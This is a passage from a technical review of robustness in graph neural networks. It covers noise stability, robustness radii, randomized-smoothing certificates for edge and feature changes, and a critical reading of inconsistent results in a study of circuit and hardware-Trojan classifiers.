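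They also claim that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness at the same level. This can't be true in general if worst-case vulnerability means the probability that some change within the budget succeeds. In the four-node example, a budget of two deletions allows seven graphs, including the original, and only one flips the prediction. A uniform draw picks that graph with probability 1/7, but an attacker can always choose it. Ennadir and colleagues make a similar claim for the average change in output, although a small average doesn't rule out a large maximum.

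For a GCN with $L$ layers and changes to node features, Abbahaddou and colleagues derive the upper bound

$$\gamma = \frac{\epsilon\,\hat w_G}{t}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W_i\rVert_\infty,$$

where $\hat w_G$ measures how strongly the graph's connections can amplify a change and $\lVert W_i\rVert_\infty$ is the size of layer $i$'s weight matrix. Apart from the division by $t$, this has the form of a Lipschitz bound. If it is one, a $\gamma$ below 1 means that no change within the budget can pass the threshold, and a $\gamma$ above 1 is no restriction on a probability. The formula would then be more useful for designing models than for estimating a flip rate.

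They used it to design GCORN, a GCN that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal, so that they barely stretch the vectors passing through them. These are the accuracies on Cora after changes to the features:

| Change to the features | GCN | GCORN |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 68.4% | 77.1% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | 41.7% | 57.6% |
| PGD attack | 54.1% | 71.1% |

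GCORN did better in all three tests and had the lowest estimated vulnerability of the models compared on Cora and arXiv. The random noise and the deliberate attack were not held to the same limit on size, so the table can't establish that strong noise is worse than an attack, as it seems to suggest. Abbahaddou and colleagues set the PGD budget as a "perturbation rate" of 15%, which has no direct equivalent in standard deviations.

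### Averaging over node features

In *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead hold one set of edge changes fixed, treat the node features as random, and calculate how far the model's output moves on average. They do this because worst-case analysis can be too pessimistic if the features that cause the largest movement rarely occur.

For a linear model the answer is exact. Suppose each node has one feature and the model adds up its neighbours' features. Let $E$ be the difference between the original and altered adjacency matrices, and let $K_{uv} = \mathbb{E}[X_uX_v]$ describe how the features of nodes $u$ and $v$ vary together. The expected squared movement is then

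$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert EX\rVert_2^2 = \sum_{u,v} K_{uv}\,(E^\top E)_{uv}.$$

If every feature has an average square of 1, adding two edges with no node in common gives a total squared change of 4, because each of the four end nodes gains one new term. Adding two edges from the same node to neighbours whose features average zero and have a correlation of 0.8 gives 5.6, because the new terms tend to reinforce each other. Adding one of these edges and deleting the other gives 2.4, because the effects partly cancel. The harm from an edge change therefore depends on the features and on which other edges change.

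Zhang and colleagues prove only an upper bound for GNNs with several layers. The quantity measures how much the output varies, so it doesn't show how often a prediction flips. Computing it also requires enough data to estimate $K$, and each node in ENZYMES has only 18 measured features.

### Random and chosen edge changes

Zhang and colleagues used their formula to build an attack, Prob-PGD, which looks for the edge changes that move the output most on average. They compared it with random changes and with Wst-PGD, an earlier attack that maximises the worst-case movement. All three methods had the same budget, 1,000 edges on Cora and 5% of the edges on the two graph classification datasets. The table shows accuracy for the GCN and for a simple version of the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' vectors without scaling them by degree:

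| Dataset and model | Unchanged | Random | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 80.1% | 78.3% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| Cora, GIN | 74.9% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| MUTAG, GCN | 70.0% | 73.2% | 69.2% | 42.9% |
| MUTAG, GIN | 82.9% | 70.5% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| ENZYMES, GCN | 56.3% | 49.6% | 52.6% | 44.3% |
| ENZYMES, GIN | 56.8% | 45.8% | 39.8% | 36.8% |

The gap between random changes and Prob-PGD ranges from almost nothing for the GCN on Cora to 30 percentage points for the GCN on MUTAG. The small gap on Cora isn't good evidence that the GCN resists attacks. A thousand edges is about 18% of Cora's total, and Geisler and colleagues' attacks used a budget of 5% to do much more damage to a GCN on the related Cora-ML. Their attacks targeted nodes with small margins, while Prob-PGD doesn't use margins or classes.

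Moving the output further did not always cause more errors. On MUTAG, Prob-PGD moved the GIN's output more than three times as far as random changes did, but it lowered accuracy by 6 points, compared with 12 for random changes. On Cora, Wst-PGD moved the GIN's output 17 times as far as random changes did but lowered accuracy less. The MUTAG figures are less certain because the test set has only about 38 graphs, so misclassifying one more graph lowers accuracy by 2.6 points.

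The random changes in this experiment mostly add edges, because the method picks pairs of nodes uniformly and reverses their connection, and most pairs are unconnected. Only one or two of the 1,000 changes on Cora are likely to be deletions. The drop in accuracy is a lower limit on the flip rate, because a change from one wrong class to another doesn't affect accuracy and a newly correct prediction cancels out a new error. For the GCN on Cora, random changes flipped at least 1.8% of the predictions on average.

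Changes chosen by a simple rule can do as much damage as an optimised attack. Abbahaddou and colleagues also tested DICE, which removes links within classes and adds links between them. With up to 10% of the edges changed, a GCN's accuracy on Cora was 74.9% under DICE and 76.7% under PGD, an optimised attack. On PubMed, PGD did more damage, with accuracy at 75.3% compared with 79.4% under DICE. DICE uses the class labels, so its changes are not neutral noise.

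## What noise stability says about the robustness radius

High noise stability doesn't guarantee that a model has a large robustness radius, because random changes can miss the few that would alter its prediction. It does guarantee a large radius for a second classifier that returns the class the model predicts most often under noise.

### Random directions and the nearest boundary

In a linear model with two classes and $d$ real-valued features, the shortest way to flip a prediction is to move the features along the gradient of the margin. Only the part of a step that lies along the gradient changes the margin. For a step in a random direction, that part is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ of the step's length, so the boundary is about $\sqrt d$ times as far away in a random direction as in the worst one. With 1,433 features, the number each paper in Cora has, $\sqrt d$ is about 38.

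Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this for linear models in *Robustness of classifiers* and extended it to models with nearly flat boundaries. They also considered an attacker who can search for the worst change, but only within the span of $m$ randomly chosen directions. The smallest change that flips the prediction is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the radius. When $m$ is 1% of $d$, this attacker needs a change only about ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker would. Noise that is mostly random but slightly adversarial can therefore be much more harmful than purely random noise.

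The result has two weaknesses for a single random direction. First, its constants are loose: for a linear model with two classes, the theorem guarantees only that, with a probability of at least 70%, the distance is between 0.31 and 33 times $\sqrt d$ times the robustness radius. Second, the boundary between each pair of nearby classes must be extremely flat. With 1,433 features and the same constants, the proof requires that a ball whose radius is 7.8 million times the robustness radius can touch every point of the boundary from either side without crossing it. When $m$ is large and equal to 1% of $d$, a ball whose radius is about 500 times the robustness radius is enough.

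Real models may follow the rule without meeting these conditions. On four image classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues compared the smallest flips they found in random subspaces with the prediction of $\sqrt{d/m}$. At $m = d/100$, the measured ratio averaged only 4% to 10% above the prediction. They did not test smaller subspaces in this comparison, so the result supports the rule better for slightly adversarial noise than for purely random noise.

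Harmful edge changes can be just as rare, even though edge changes have no directions or smooth boundaries. If a link to exactly one of the 2,707 other papers in Cora would flip a paper's prediction, its edge radius is 0, but a single random change to its links would cause that flip only 0.04% of the time.

### Estimating the radius from a flip rate

For a linear model with two classes, the flip rate under Gaussian noise determines the radius exactly. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ flips a share $\mu$ of the predictions, and $\mu$ is below one half, then

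$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on the standard normal distribution with a share $\mu$ of the distribution below it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. With 3,072 features, as in a small colour photograph, the typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original input, about 24 times as far.

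This agrees with Fawzi and colleagues' result, but it also shows that a low flip rate is less reassuring than it seems. In a high-dimensional linear model, even a flip rate of 1% means that the boundary is very close compared with the size of the noise.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most images, this distance was close to the linear prediction. The largest departures came from a model trained to resist attacks, whose errors were further away than predicted. But the measured distances are upper bounds, so the true ones could be smaller.

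The formula can mislead when it uses the flip rate for only one rival class, because the boundary with another class may be closer. In one of their examples, an ImageNet model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that class found one at 0.189. But a search that allowed any class found an error at only 0.024, where the model classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

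Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any classifier. If the error rate under noise is $\mu$, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The robustness radius is instead measured from the original input. Suppose a model with 1,433 features changes its prediction exactly when the features move more than 18 from the original. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves them about 19, so it changes the prediction for more than 99% of the copies, although the radius is 18.

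### What noise can prove about the model itself

If a noisy copy of the graph flips the prediction, its distance from the original is an upper bound on the robustness radius, just as it is for a successful attack. This bound is usually loose, but moving the copy back towards the original until the prediction is about to change back can tighten it.

For edge deletions, noise can also give a lower bound on the robustness radius, because every possible deletion has a known probability. In the four-node example, suppose each edge disappears with probability 0.2. The chance of deleting one particular edge and keeping the other two is $0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 12.8\%$. If any single deletion flipped the prediction, the flip rate would be at least 12.8%. The flip rate is only 3.2%, so no single deletion flips the prediction.

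This takes more computation as the number of edges grows. Suppose 30 edges can affect a node and each disappears with probability 0.03. Ruling out a flip from the deletion of any one edge at 95% confidence takes about 240 draws without a flip, while testing those deletions directly takes 30 runs. For deletions of two edges, it takes about 7,800 draws or 435 direct tests. Noise gives useful lower bounds on the robustness radius only when it is part of the classifier.

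### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a base classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ predicts most often when noise is added to the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the best possible robustness guarantee for Gaussian noise when nothing else is known about $f$.

Suppose $f$ predicts class A on a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies of $x$. If A is also $f$'s prediction for $x$ itself, $p$ is the noise stability. The smoothed classifier then keeps its prediction for every change shorter than

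$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The derivation has four steps:

1. A change $\delta$ to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The smoothed prediction is safe if A still has more than half of the votes afterwards.
2. Since only $p$ is known, the proof considers the worst base classifier with that value of $p$. It predicts another class at the points that become relatively more likely when the cloud moves.
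3. For Gaussian noise, how much more likely a point becomes depends only on its position along $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$.
4. After the change, A's share under this classifier is $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\right)$. It stays above one half as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $R$.

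In the four-node example, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ leaves the prediction unchanged 93.3% of the time, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.933) = 1.5$. The certified radius is therefore $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$, which is the exact L2 radius for all four features. Noise levels of 0.25 and 1 give different flip rates but the same radius. The certified radius is exact because the model is linear, so smoothing doesn't change its predictions and it is itself the worst-case classifier in the proof.

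With more than two classes, the runner-up's share $p_B$ can improve the bound:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

If the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, this formula gives a radius of $0.77\sigma$, compared with $0.25\sigma$ from the top class alone.

The guarantee is closely related to dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues cite later work proving that $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of change in the input. Smoothing therefore creates a kind of margin with a known Lipschitz constant, however steep the base classifier is.

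### Which classifier the guarantee covers

The certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. Suppose a base model has one feature and predicts class A everywhere except between 0.98 and 0.99, where it predicts B. At $x = 1$, the base model's robustness radius is 0.01. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves the input into that band only 0.8% of the time, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 1.2. A user who runs the base model once on each input can rely on the prediction staying the same only for changes smaller than 0.01.

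Some papers confuse the base classifier's radius with the smoothed classifier's. An appendix to *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) claims that the difference in certified robustness becomes negligible at high confidence, so the base classifier's radius follows from the smoothed one's. This doesn't follow, because the confidence level only covers error in estimating $p$. In the example above, the base classifier's radius would still be 0.01 even if $p$ were estimated perfectly. *EvA* (2025), a paper on graph attacks, correctly states that the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and holds for any base model.

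Adding noise inside a network does not automatically guarantee a robustness radius either. Ennadir and colleagues prove a bound for two-layer GCNs with noisy hidden layers. The bound grows with the square of the size of the edge change and halves when the noise scale doubles. It limits only the average change in output, so it doesn't give a radius for an individual prediction.

To benefit from a smoothing certificate, a deployed system must predict by majority vote. It must run the classifier many times per prediction and be able to abstain when the vote is close. At a failure probability of 0.1%, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force abstentions inside the certified radius by moving the vote close to a tie.

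The base model usually needs training on noisy inputs too, or its votes will be poor. Even with such training, larger radii reduce accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show:

| L2 radius | Noise level $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right and for which it has a certificate at that radius.

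### How the number of draws limits the radius

The exact value of $p$ is unknown for a neural network, so a certificate uses a lower confidence limit. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 draws to guess the top class, then 100,000 new draws to estimate its share. In the four-node example, 67 flips in 1,000 draws give an upper confidence limit of 8.4% for the flip rate, so the certified radius is 0.69 instead of 0.75. With 7 flips in 100 draws, the upper limit is 13.9% and the certified radius is 0.54.

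Even a unanimous vote has a limited radius. If all $n$ draws agree, the lower limit on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of a false certificate. The largest possible radius is therefore

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

For $\alpha = 0.001$, this gives:

| Draws, all for the same class | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50\sigma$ |
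| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | $4.35\sigma$ |

At the bottom of the table, taking ten times as many draws raises the largest radius that can be certified by only about half a standard deviation of the noise. Nodes with exactly the same certified radius have probably reached this limit, and their true radii may be much larger. Raising $\sigma$ also raises the limit, but it makes the noisy inputs harder for the base model to classify.

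### Random edge deletion

The same reasoning works for noise that only deletes edges, each with probability $q$. The base model predicts class A on a share $p$ of the noisy graphs, and A needs more than half of the votes to win.

First, suppose an attacker inserts $a$ edges. With probability $q^a$, the noise deletes all of them. The noisy graphs in these cases have the same distribution as they would without the attack, so A wins a share $p$ of them. In the worst case, A loses every vote when any of the inserted edges remains. The prediction survives if

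$$p\,q^a > \frac12.$$

Now suppose the attacker deletes $b$ edges instead. The noise would have deleted all $b$ of them from the original graph with probability $q^b$, and the noisy graphs in those cases match those from the attacked graph. In the worst case, all the votes against A, a share $1-p$ of the total, came from these cases. Their share on the attacked graph is then $(1-p)/q^b$, and the prediction survives if

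$$\frac{1-p}{q^b} < \frac12.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.9$, the first condition holds for up to 6 insertions, since $0.95 \times 0.9^6 = 0.505$. The second holds for up to 21 deletions, since $0.05/0.9^{21} = 0.457$. The table gives the budgets for other vote shares at $q = 0.9$, ignoring sampling error:

| Share of votes for A | Insertions survived | Deletions survived |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 |
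| 0.95 | 6 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 37 |
| 1 | 6 | unlimited |

These are separate budgets, so the 0.95 row does not cover 6 insertions and 21 deletions together. For a combined attack, the condition is

$$q^a\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{q^b}\right) > \frac12,$$

which allows, for example, 3 insertions and 17 deletions. Sampling error can also reduce the budgets. If A wins 950 of 1,000 draws, its lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.925, which is enough for only 5 insertions.

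No vote share can certify more than 6 insertions at this noise level, because $0.9^7$ is below one half. Certifying 20 would require deleting each edge with probability at least 0.966. A paper with four links would then lose all of them in about 87% of the noisy graphs, and the model would have to classify it mostly from its own words.

The four-node example shows how smoothing changes the radius. If each edge disappears with probability 0.2, the flip rate is 3.2%. The deletion condition certifies one deletion, since $0.032/0.2 = 0.16$, but not two, since $0.032/0.2^2 = 0.8$. The certified radius of one deletion is exact, because deleting the links to both neighbours with feature 1 gives class B 80% of the votes.

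With $q = 0.9$, the smoothed classifier's prediction does not change when all three edges are deleted, but the base model's radius is still 1. The noise usually removes the link to the neighbour with feature −1.5, so the smoothed classifier relies mainly on $v$'s own feature and predicts A.

### Noise that adds and deletes edges

Bojchevski and colleagues extended this method to noise that deletes existing edges with probability $p_-$ and adds missing ones with probability $p_+$. They were the first to apply randomized smoothing to GNNs. Their certificate works for node features as well as edges, and for any GNN, including graph classifiers. To test a budget of $a$ insertions and $b$ deletions, it follows four steps:

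1. Consider only the $a+b$ entries that the attacker changes. The noise treats all the others the same way before and after the attack.
2. Sort the noisy graphs into $a+b+1$ groups by how many of these entries differ from the original. Within each group, the attack changes every graph's probability by the same factor.
3. Start with the groups that the attack makes relatively less likely, and assign them to class A until their total probability under the original noise is $p$. The last group may need to be split.
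4. Add up the probability of these assignments under the noise around the attacked graph. If it is above one half, the prediction is certified.

The number of groups depends on the budget but not on the size of the graph. An earlier method for binary data could need up to about $n^4$ groups for a graph with $n$ nodes. Certifying all test nodes in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, most of which was spent running the GNN on noisy graphs.

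Using separate rates made a large difference to the certificates for word features. These are the average certified radii for a GCN, in words removed or added:

| Noise | Words removed | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| $p_- = p_+ = 0.1$ | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_- = 0.6$, $p_+ = 0.01$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $p_- = 0.8$, $p_+ = 0.01$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_- = 0.8$, $p_+ = 0$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The last row is consistent with the limit for deletion noise. At a deletion rate of 0.8, no vote share can certify more than three added words, because $0.8^4$ is below one half.

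Edges were harder to certify than features, and edge insertions were the hardest because certifying them requires a very low flip rate. In the experiment with $p_- = 0.4$ and $p_+ = 0.00002$ from the discussion of noise distributions, for example, the two-class certificate could prove robustness to one inserted edge only if the flip rate were below about 0.0017%. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to edge changes.

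Larger values of $p_+$ make insertions easier to certify because the noise is more likely to add the attacker's edges anyway. In the extreme case, $p_- + p_+ = 1$, each edge is equally likely to appear in a noisy graph whether or not it was in the original. The certificate is then unlimited, but the noisy graphs carry no information about the original edges.

If the observed graph already contains edges added by an attacker, a deletion certificate that covers removing all of them proves that the smoothed classifier makes the same prediction on the clean graph.

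### Attackers who control whole nodes

A certificate for a few changed words doesn't cover an attacker who can rewrite a node's entire feature vector. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) address this in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* by making use of the way information travels through a GNN. Their noise deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and masks all of a node's features with probability $p_a$. The attacker can affect a vote only if information from a node they control reaches the target.

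If a single path of $\ell$ edges connects a controlled node to the target, its information arrives with probability

$$\Delta = (1-p_d)^\ell(1-p_a).$$

The attacker can lower the top class's share by at most $\Delta$ and raise the runner-up's by at most $\Delta$, so the prediction is safe if the top class leads by more than $2\Delta$. For several controlled nodes, the combined $\Delta$ is at most one minus the product of each node's chance of failing to reach the target.

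For example, suppose both probabilities are 0.5 and the vote is 95% to 5%. The certificate then requires $\Delta$ to be below 0.45. A direct neighbour has a $\Delta$ of 0.25, and a node two steps away with one path to the target has 0.125. The certificate therefore covers two controlled neighbours, with a combined $\Delta$ of 0.44, or four such nodes at two steps, with 0.41. It doesn't cover control of the target itself, which has a $\Delta$ of 0.5 because its features reach the vote half the time regardless of the edges.

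Scholten and colleagues certified predictions on Cora-ML in 17 seconds, compared with up to 25 minutes for the earlier method. Removing some edges from the graph in advance improved the certificates further, because it left fewer paths to the target. But their method requires a known graph structure, so it can't certify predictions against unknown edge insertions, which could create any number of new paths.

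### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

Certifying robustness to many edge insertions used to lower accuracy so much that the result had little practical use. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditVotes*, note that accuracy on the unchanged graph falls below 50% when $p_+ = 0.1$. On Cora-ML, noise at that rate adds about 280 random edges per node.

Lai and colleagues make two changes to the smoothing procedure. Before the GNN classifies a noisy graph, a preprocessing step removes unlikely edges and adds likely ones, using only the nodes' features. After classification, a filter discards votes in which the GNN had low confidence. The first change doesn't affect the guarantee because the preprocessing step becomes part of the base classifier. For the second, they prove a new certificate that holds for any filter that depends only on the noisy graph.

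On Citeseer, with a budget of 20 inserted edges, ordinary smoothing's accuracy on the unchanged graph and its certified accuracy were both 14.7%. Every correct prediction therefore had a certificate, but the noise had reduced accuracy below the 16.7% expected from random guesses among six classes. Repairing the noisy graphs with a learned measure of feature similarity raised accuracy on the unchanged graph to 70.9%. Adding the confidence filter gave a certified accuracy of 72.6%. Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy within one version of the method, but these two figures come from different versions.

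For Cora-ML, Lai and colleagues report improvements over ordinary smoothing of 437.1% in ordinary accuracy and 409.3% in certified accuracy at the same budget. These are relative gains. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the ordinary accuracy of ordinary smoothing must have been at most 18.6%.

A certified accuracy above 70% with 20 inserted edges is a large advance, but part of it may come from relying less on the graph. The repair step predicts edges from node features alone, so an attacker who changes only edges can't affect its predictions. A classifier that ignores edges has a certified accuracy against edge changes equal to its ordinary accuracy, so a comparison with one would show how much the graph still contributes. The certificates also don't cover changes to the node features, which the repair step depends on.

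Lai and colleagues also tested an existing version of smoothing that uses no random noise. It assigns every edge to one of a fixed number of groups, classifies the node once with each group, and takes a majority vote. An inserted or deleted edge affects only one group, so it reduces the top class's lead by at most two votes. With 30 groups and a vote of 24 to 6, the prediction is guaranteed to survive 8 edge changes, without sampling. The method's weakness is that each group contains only a small part of the graph. On Cora-ML, the repair step improved the method's ordinary accuracy by 12.7% and its certified accuracy by 13.9%. On a graph with more than two million nodes, Lai and colleagues' additions to a related method increased its running time by less than 6%.

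## Reading the three measures together: a study of circuit classifiers

In their circuit study, Karn and colleagues report a margin, a radius and a noise measure for the same predictions, and the share of predictions that an attack flipped, so readers can check the measures against one another. Several give conflicting results, and readers can use the reported numbers to help explain why.

### Tasks and models

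A netlist lists the logic gates in a chip design and the wires between them, so it can be represented as a graph with gates as nodes and wires as edges. Karn and colleagues trained classifiers on standard benchmark circuits for two tasks. The first is to identify which of eight types a gate is, such as AND, XOR or inverter. The second is to find hardware Trojans, malicious circuitry that stays dormant until a rare trigger activates it. For this task, they inserted three kinds of Trojan into the circuits and trained separate models to label single gates, groups of connected gates (subgraphs) and whole circuits as clean or infected.

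The main models are two-layer GCNs. Their test accuracy was 92.3% for gate types, 100% for Trojan gates, 99.0% for subgraphs and 92.9% for whole circuits, although the last test set contains only 14 circuits.

The study is meant for customers who buy predictions from a cloud service and can't see the model. Karn and colleagues therefore ran their models on a public cloud and aimed to measure them through queries alone. Queries are enough only if the service returns a score for every class. Their attack, PGD, also needs gradients, and the paper doesn't explain how a customer would get them. Estimating a gradient by changing one feature at a time takes 27 queries for 26 features, so a 40-step attack on one gate would take 1,080 queries.

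### Thresholds for "robust" and "vulnerable"

Besides the margin, radius and noise measure, the study reports the local Lipschitz constant and two other measures of sensitivity. The Jacobian norm is the overall size of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the features, and the Hessian curvature shows how quickly the slope itself changes. Karn and colleagues set these thresholds:

| Measure | Robust | Highly vulnerable |
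|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | below 1 | above 3 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | below 1 | above 3 |
| Hessian curvature | below 0.1 | above 1 |
| Prediction margin | above 1 | below 0.1 |
| Robustness radius | above 0.5 | below 0.1 |
| "Noise stability" | below 0.1 | above 0.5 |

The "noise stability" in the last row is a form of output variation and rises as a model becomes less stable, so "noise variation" is a clearer name for it. It can't be a probability, because some of its values are above 5.

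The margin, radius and noise variation all depend on the scale of the logits or the features, so fixed thresholds for them are hard to justify.

Karn and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures every kind of fragility and that no model is robust at every task. They advise customers to rely on the margin and the Jacobian norm when looking for Trojan gates, on the Lipschitz constant for subgraphs, and on the radius and noise measure for whole circuits.

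### Trojan gates: a radius of 20 and a flip rate of 84%

These are the results for the GCN that labels single gates as clean or infected:

| Measure | Clean gates | Trojan gates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 0.86 | 14.44 |
| Mean Lipschitz constant | 0.55 | 2.35 |
| Radius | 20 for every gate | 20 for every gate |
| Mean noise variation | 0.023 | 0.097 |

None of the six measures puts either class in the "highly vulnerable" range. Yet PGD with a stated budget of 5 flipped 84% of the predictions on the same sample of 100 gates from each class. The precision, recall and accuracy after the attack are possible only if the predictions flipped for all 100 gates of one class and 68 of the other. If the budget and the radius are in the same units, at least 168 of the 200 gates have a radius of no more than 5.

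The radius values are most likely identical because the search stopped at a limit of 20 without finding a flip.

Another possibility is that the attack's budget was not 5. The methods section defines $\epsilon$ as the radius of the L2 ball that contains the attack's changes, but a table caption describes the same $\epsilon$ as the step size for computing the measures by finite differences, which means comparing outputs at two nearby inputs. If the caption is right, the total change may have had no limit, and 40 steps of length 1 could have moved the features by up to 40. But this doesn't explain a second attack, which flipped 50.5% of the predictions with 40 steps of length 0.4, because those steps can move the features by at most about 16.

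The radius and the budget could also be in different units, for example if Karn and colleagues rescaled the features for only one measurement. The paper gives no unit for the radius.

The other measures support the first explanation. Dividing the mean margin by the mean Lipschitz constant gives rough radii of 1.5 for clean gates and 6.2 for Trojan gates. A budget of 2 should therefore flip most clean gates and few others, a budget of 5 should come close to flipping many Trojan gates too, and a budget of 12 should flip nearly all gates. The highest reported flip rates at these budgets were 50.5%, 84% and 100%. This is only a rough check, because it uses ratios of averages and the margins of clean gates vary widely.

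If the check is right, Trojan gates are harder to flip than clean ones. Their outputs change about four times as fast, but their margins are about 17 times as large, which more than makes up for the faster change. Karn and colleagues call these large margins "brittle overconfidence" and reach the opposite conclusion because the outputs change faster.

The attack also needs a carefully chosen step size. With a budget of 12, steps of length 2 flipped every prediction, but steps of length 6 flipped only 83%, slightly fewer than the attack flipped with a budget of 5. In their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat any fall in the flip rate at a larger budget as a sign of a flawed attack.

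### Gate types: a radius of 0.02 and a flip rate of 31%

The results for gate types have the opposite problem. The mean radius ranges from 0.012 for NAND gates to 0.032 for buffers, so all eight types count as highly vulnerable. But PGD with a stated budget of 5, about 240 times the average radius, flipped only 30.7% of the predictions. The radius thresholds therefore label this task vulnerable and the other robust, even though this task had the lower flip rate.

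The radii also conflict with the reported Lipschitz constants. The mean margins would have to fall by 100 to 260 per unit of change to reach zero within such short distances, but the mean Lipschitz constants are only 2.3 to 6.7. Dividing margin by Lipschitz constant gives radii of 0.26 to 2.9, which are 22 to 99 times the reported ones.

A difference in units could explain this gap. The attack may also have missed many flips, since its steps were about 50 times as long as the average radius and could have jumped over a narrow region where the prediction changes. Rerunning the model on each change that supposedly flips a prediction would show whether the reported radii are correct. If a change of length 0.02 does flip the prediction, the radius is that small and the attack missed the flip.

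The flip rate is also uncertain. The reported rate, 30.7%, and the accuracy after the attack, 69.3%, add up to exactly 100%. This would be expected if the model had classified every gate in the sample correctly before the attack, but its overall accuracy is only 92%. Either Karn and colleagues selected correctly classified gates, the match is a coincidence, or the 30.7% is an error rate and not a flip rate.

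### Subgraphs and whole circuits

In the main results for whole circuits, the reported radius is 0 in both classes. A later summary instead gives a radius of 0 for infected circuits and 20 for clean ones, and describes this as a collapse. The 20 may come from the results for gates or subgraphs.

A radius of zero would also put every circuit exactly on the boundary between the classes, which doesn't fit with mean margins of 0.35 for clean circuits and 0.13 for infected ones. At the mean Lipschitz constant of about 0.0001, removing either margin would take a change of more than 1,000 units. Zero may be a default value that the search returned when it failed.

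PGD flipped four of the 14 circuits with a budget of 0.3 but only three with a budget of 20. Again, the larger budget should have flipped at least as many. The noise in this test may explain the result. After the attack, Karn and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the features. On one gate with 26 features, this noise has a typical length of $0.1\sqrt{26} \approx 0.51$, which is more than the budget of 0.3. On a circuit with 1,000 gates, it would be about 16. The methods section says the noise stays within the same limit as the attack, but the description of the experiment has it added afterwards. If nothing reduced the noise, the four flips don't show that a change of 0.3 is enough to flip a circuit.

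The subgraph results are also based on few examples. The flip rate of 9.68% equals three in 31, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 26%. The study describes a sample of 20 subgraphs per class, but its precision and recall suggest that the test set contained only 11 clean ones. The mean margin of infected subgraphs, 87.8, is no more informative than the flip rate, because the standard deviation of 266 means that a few subgraphs had very large margins.

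The comparison table wrongly lists the subgraph GCN's noise variation as 0.000. The main results list it as 4.68 for clean samples and 5.46 for infected ones, and the other entries in that row of the comparison table are averages of the two classes, so the GCN's entry should be 5.07. The error makes the GCN look like the most stable of the three subgraph models when it is the least stable, since the other two have values of 2.51 and 1.22.

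### What the noise measure adds

The noise variation gives almost the same information as the Jacobian norm. It is between 0.0086 and 0.0096 times the norm in all five gate-type models, and 0.040 to 0.041 times the norm in the three models that detect Trojan gates.

A constant ratio is what one would expect from very weak noise. If $J$ is the Jacobian and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the output moves by approximately $J\eta$, and

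$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\eta\rVert_2 \approx k\,\sigma\,\lVert J\rVert_F.$$

The factor $k$ is about 0.8 if all the movement is along one line, as it nearly is with two classes, and closer to 1 if it is spread over many directions. The two sets of ratios would fit noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 for gate types and 0.05 for Trojan gates. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically moves a gate's 26 features by a distance of only 0.25, compared with the attack's budget of 5.

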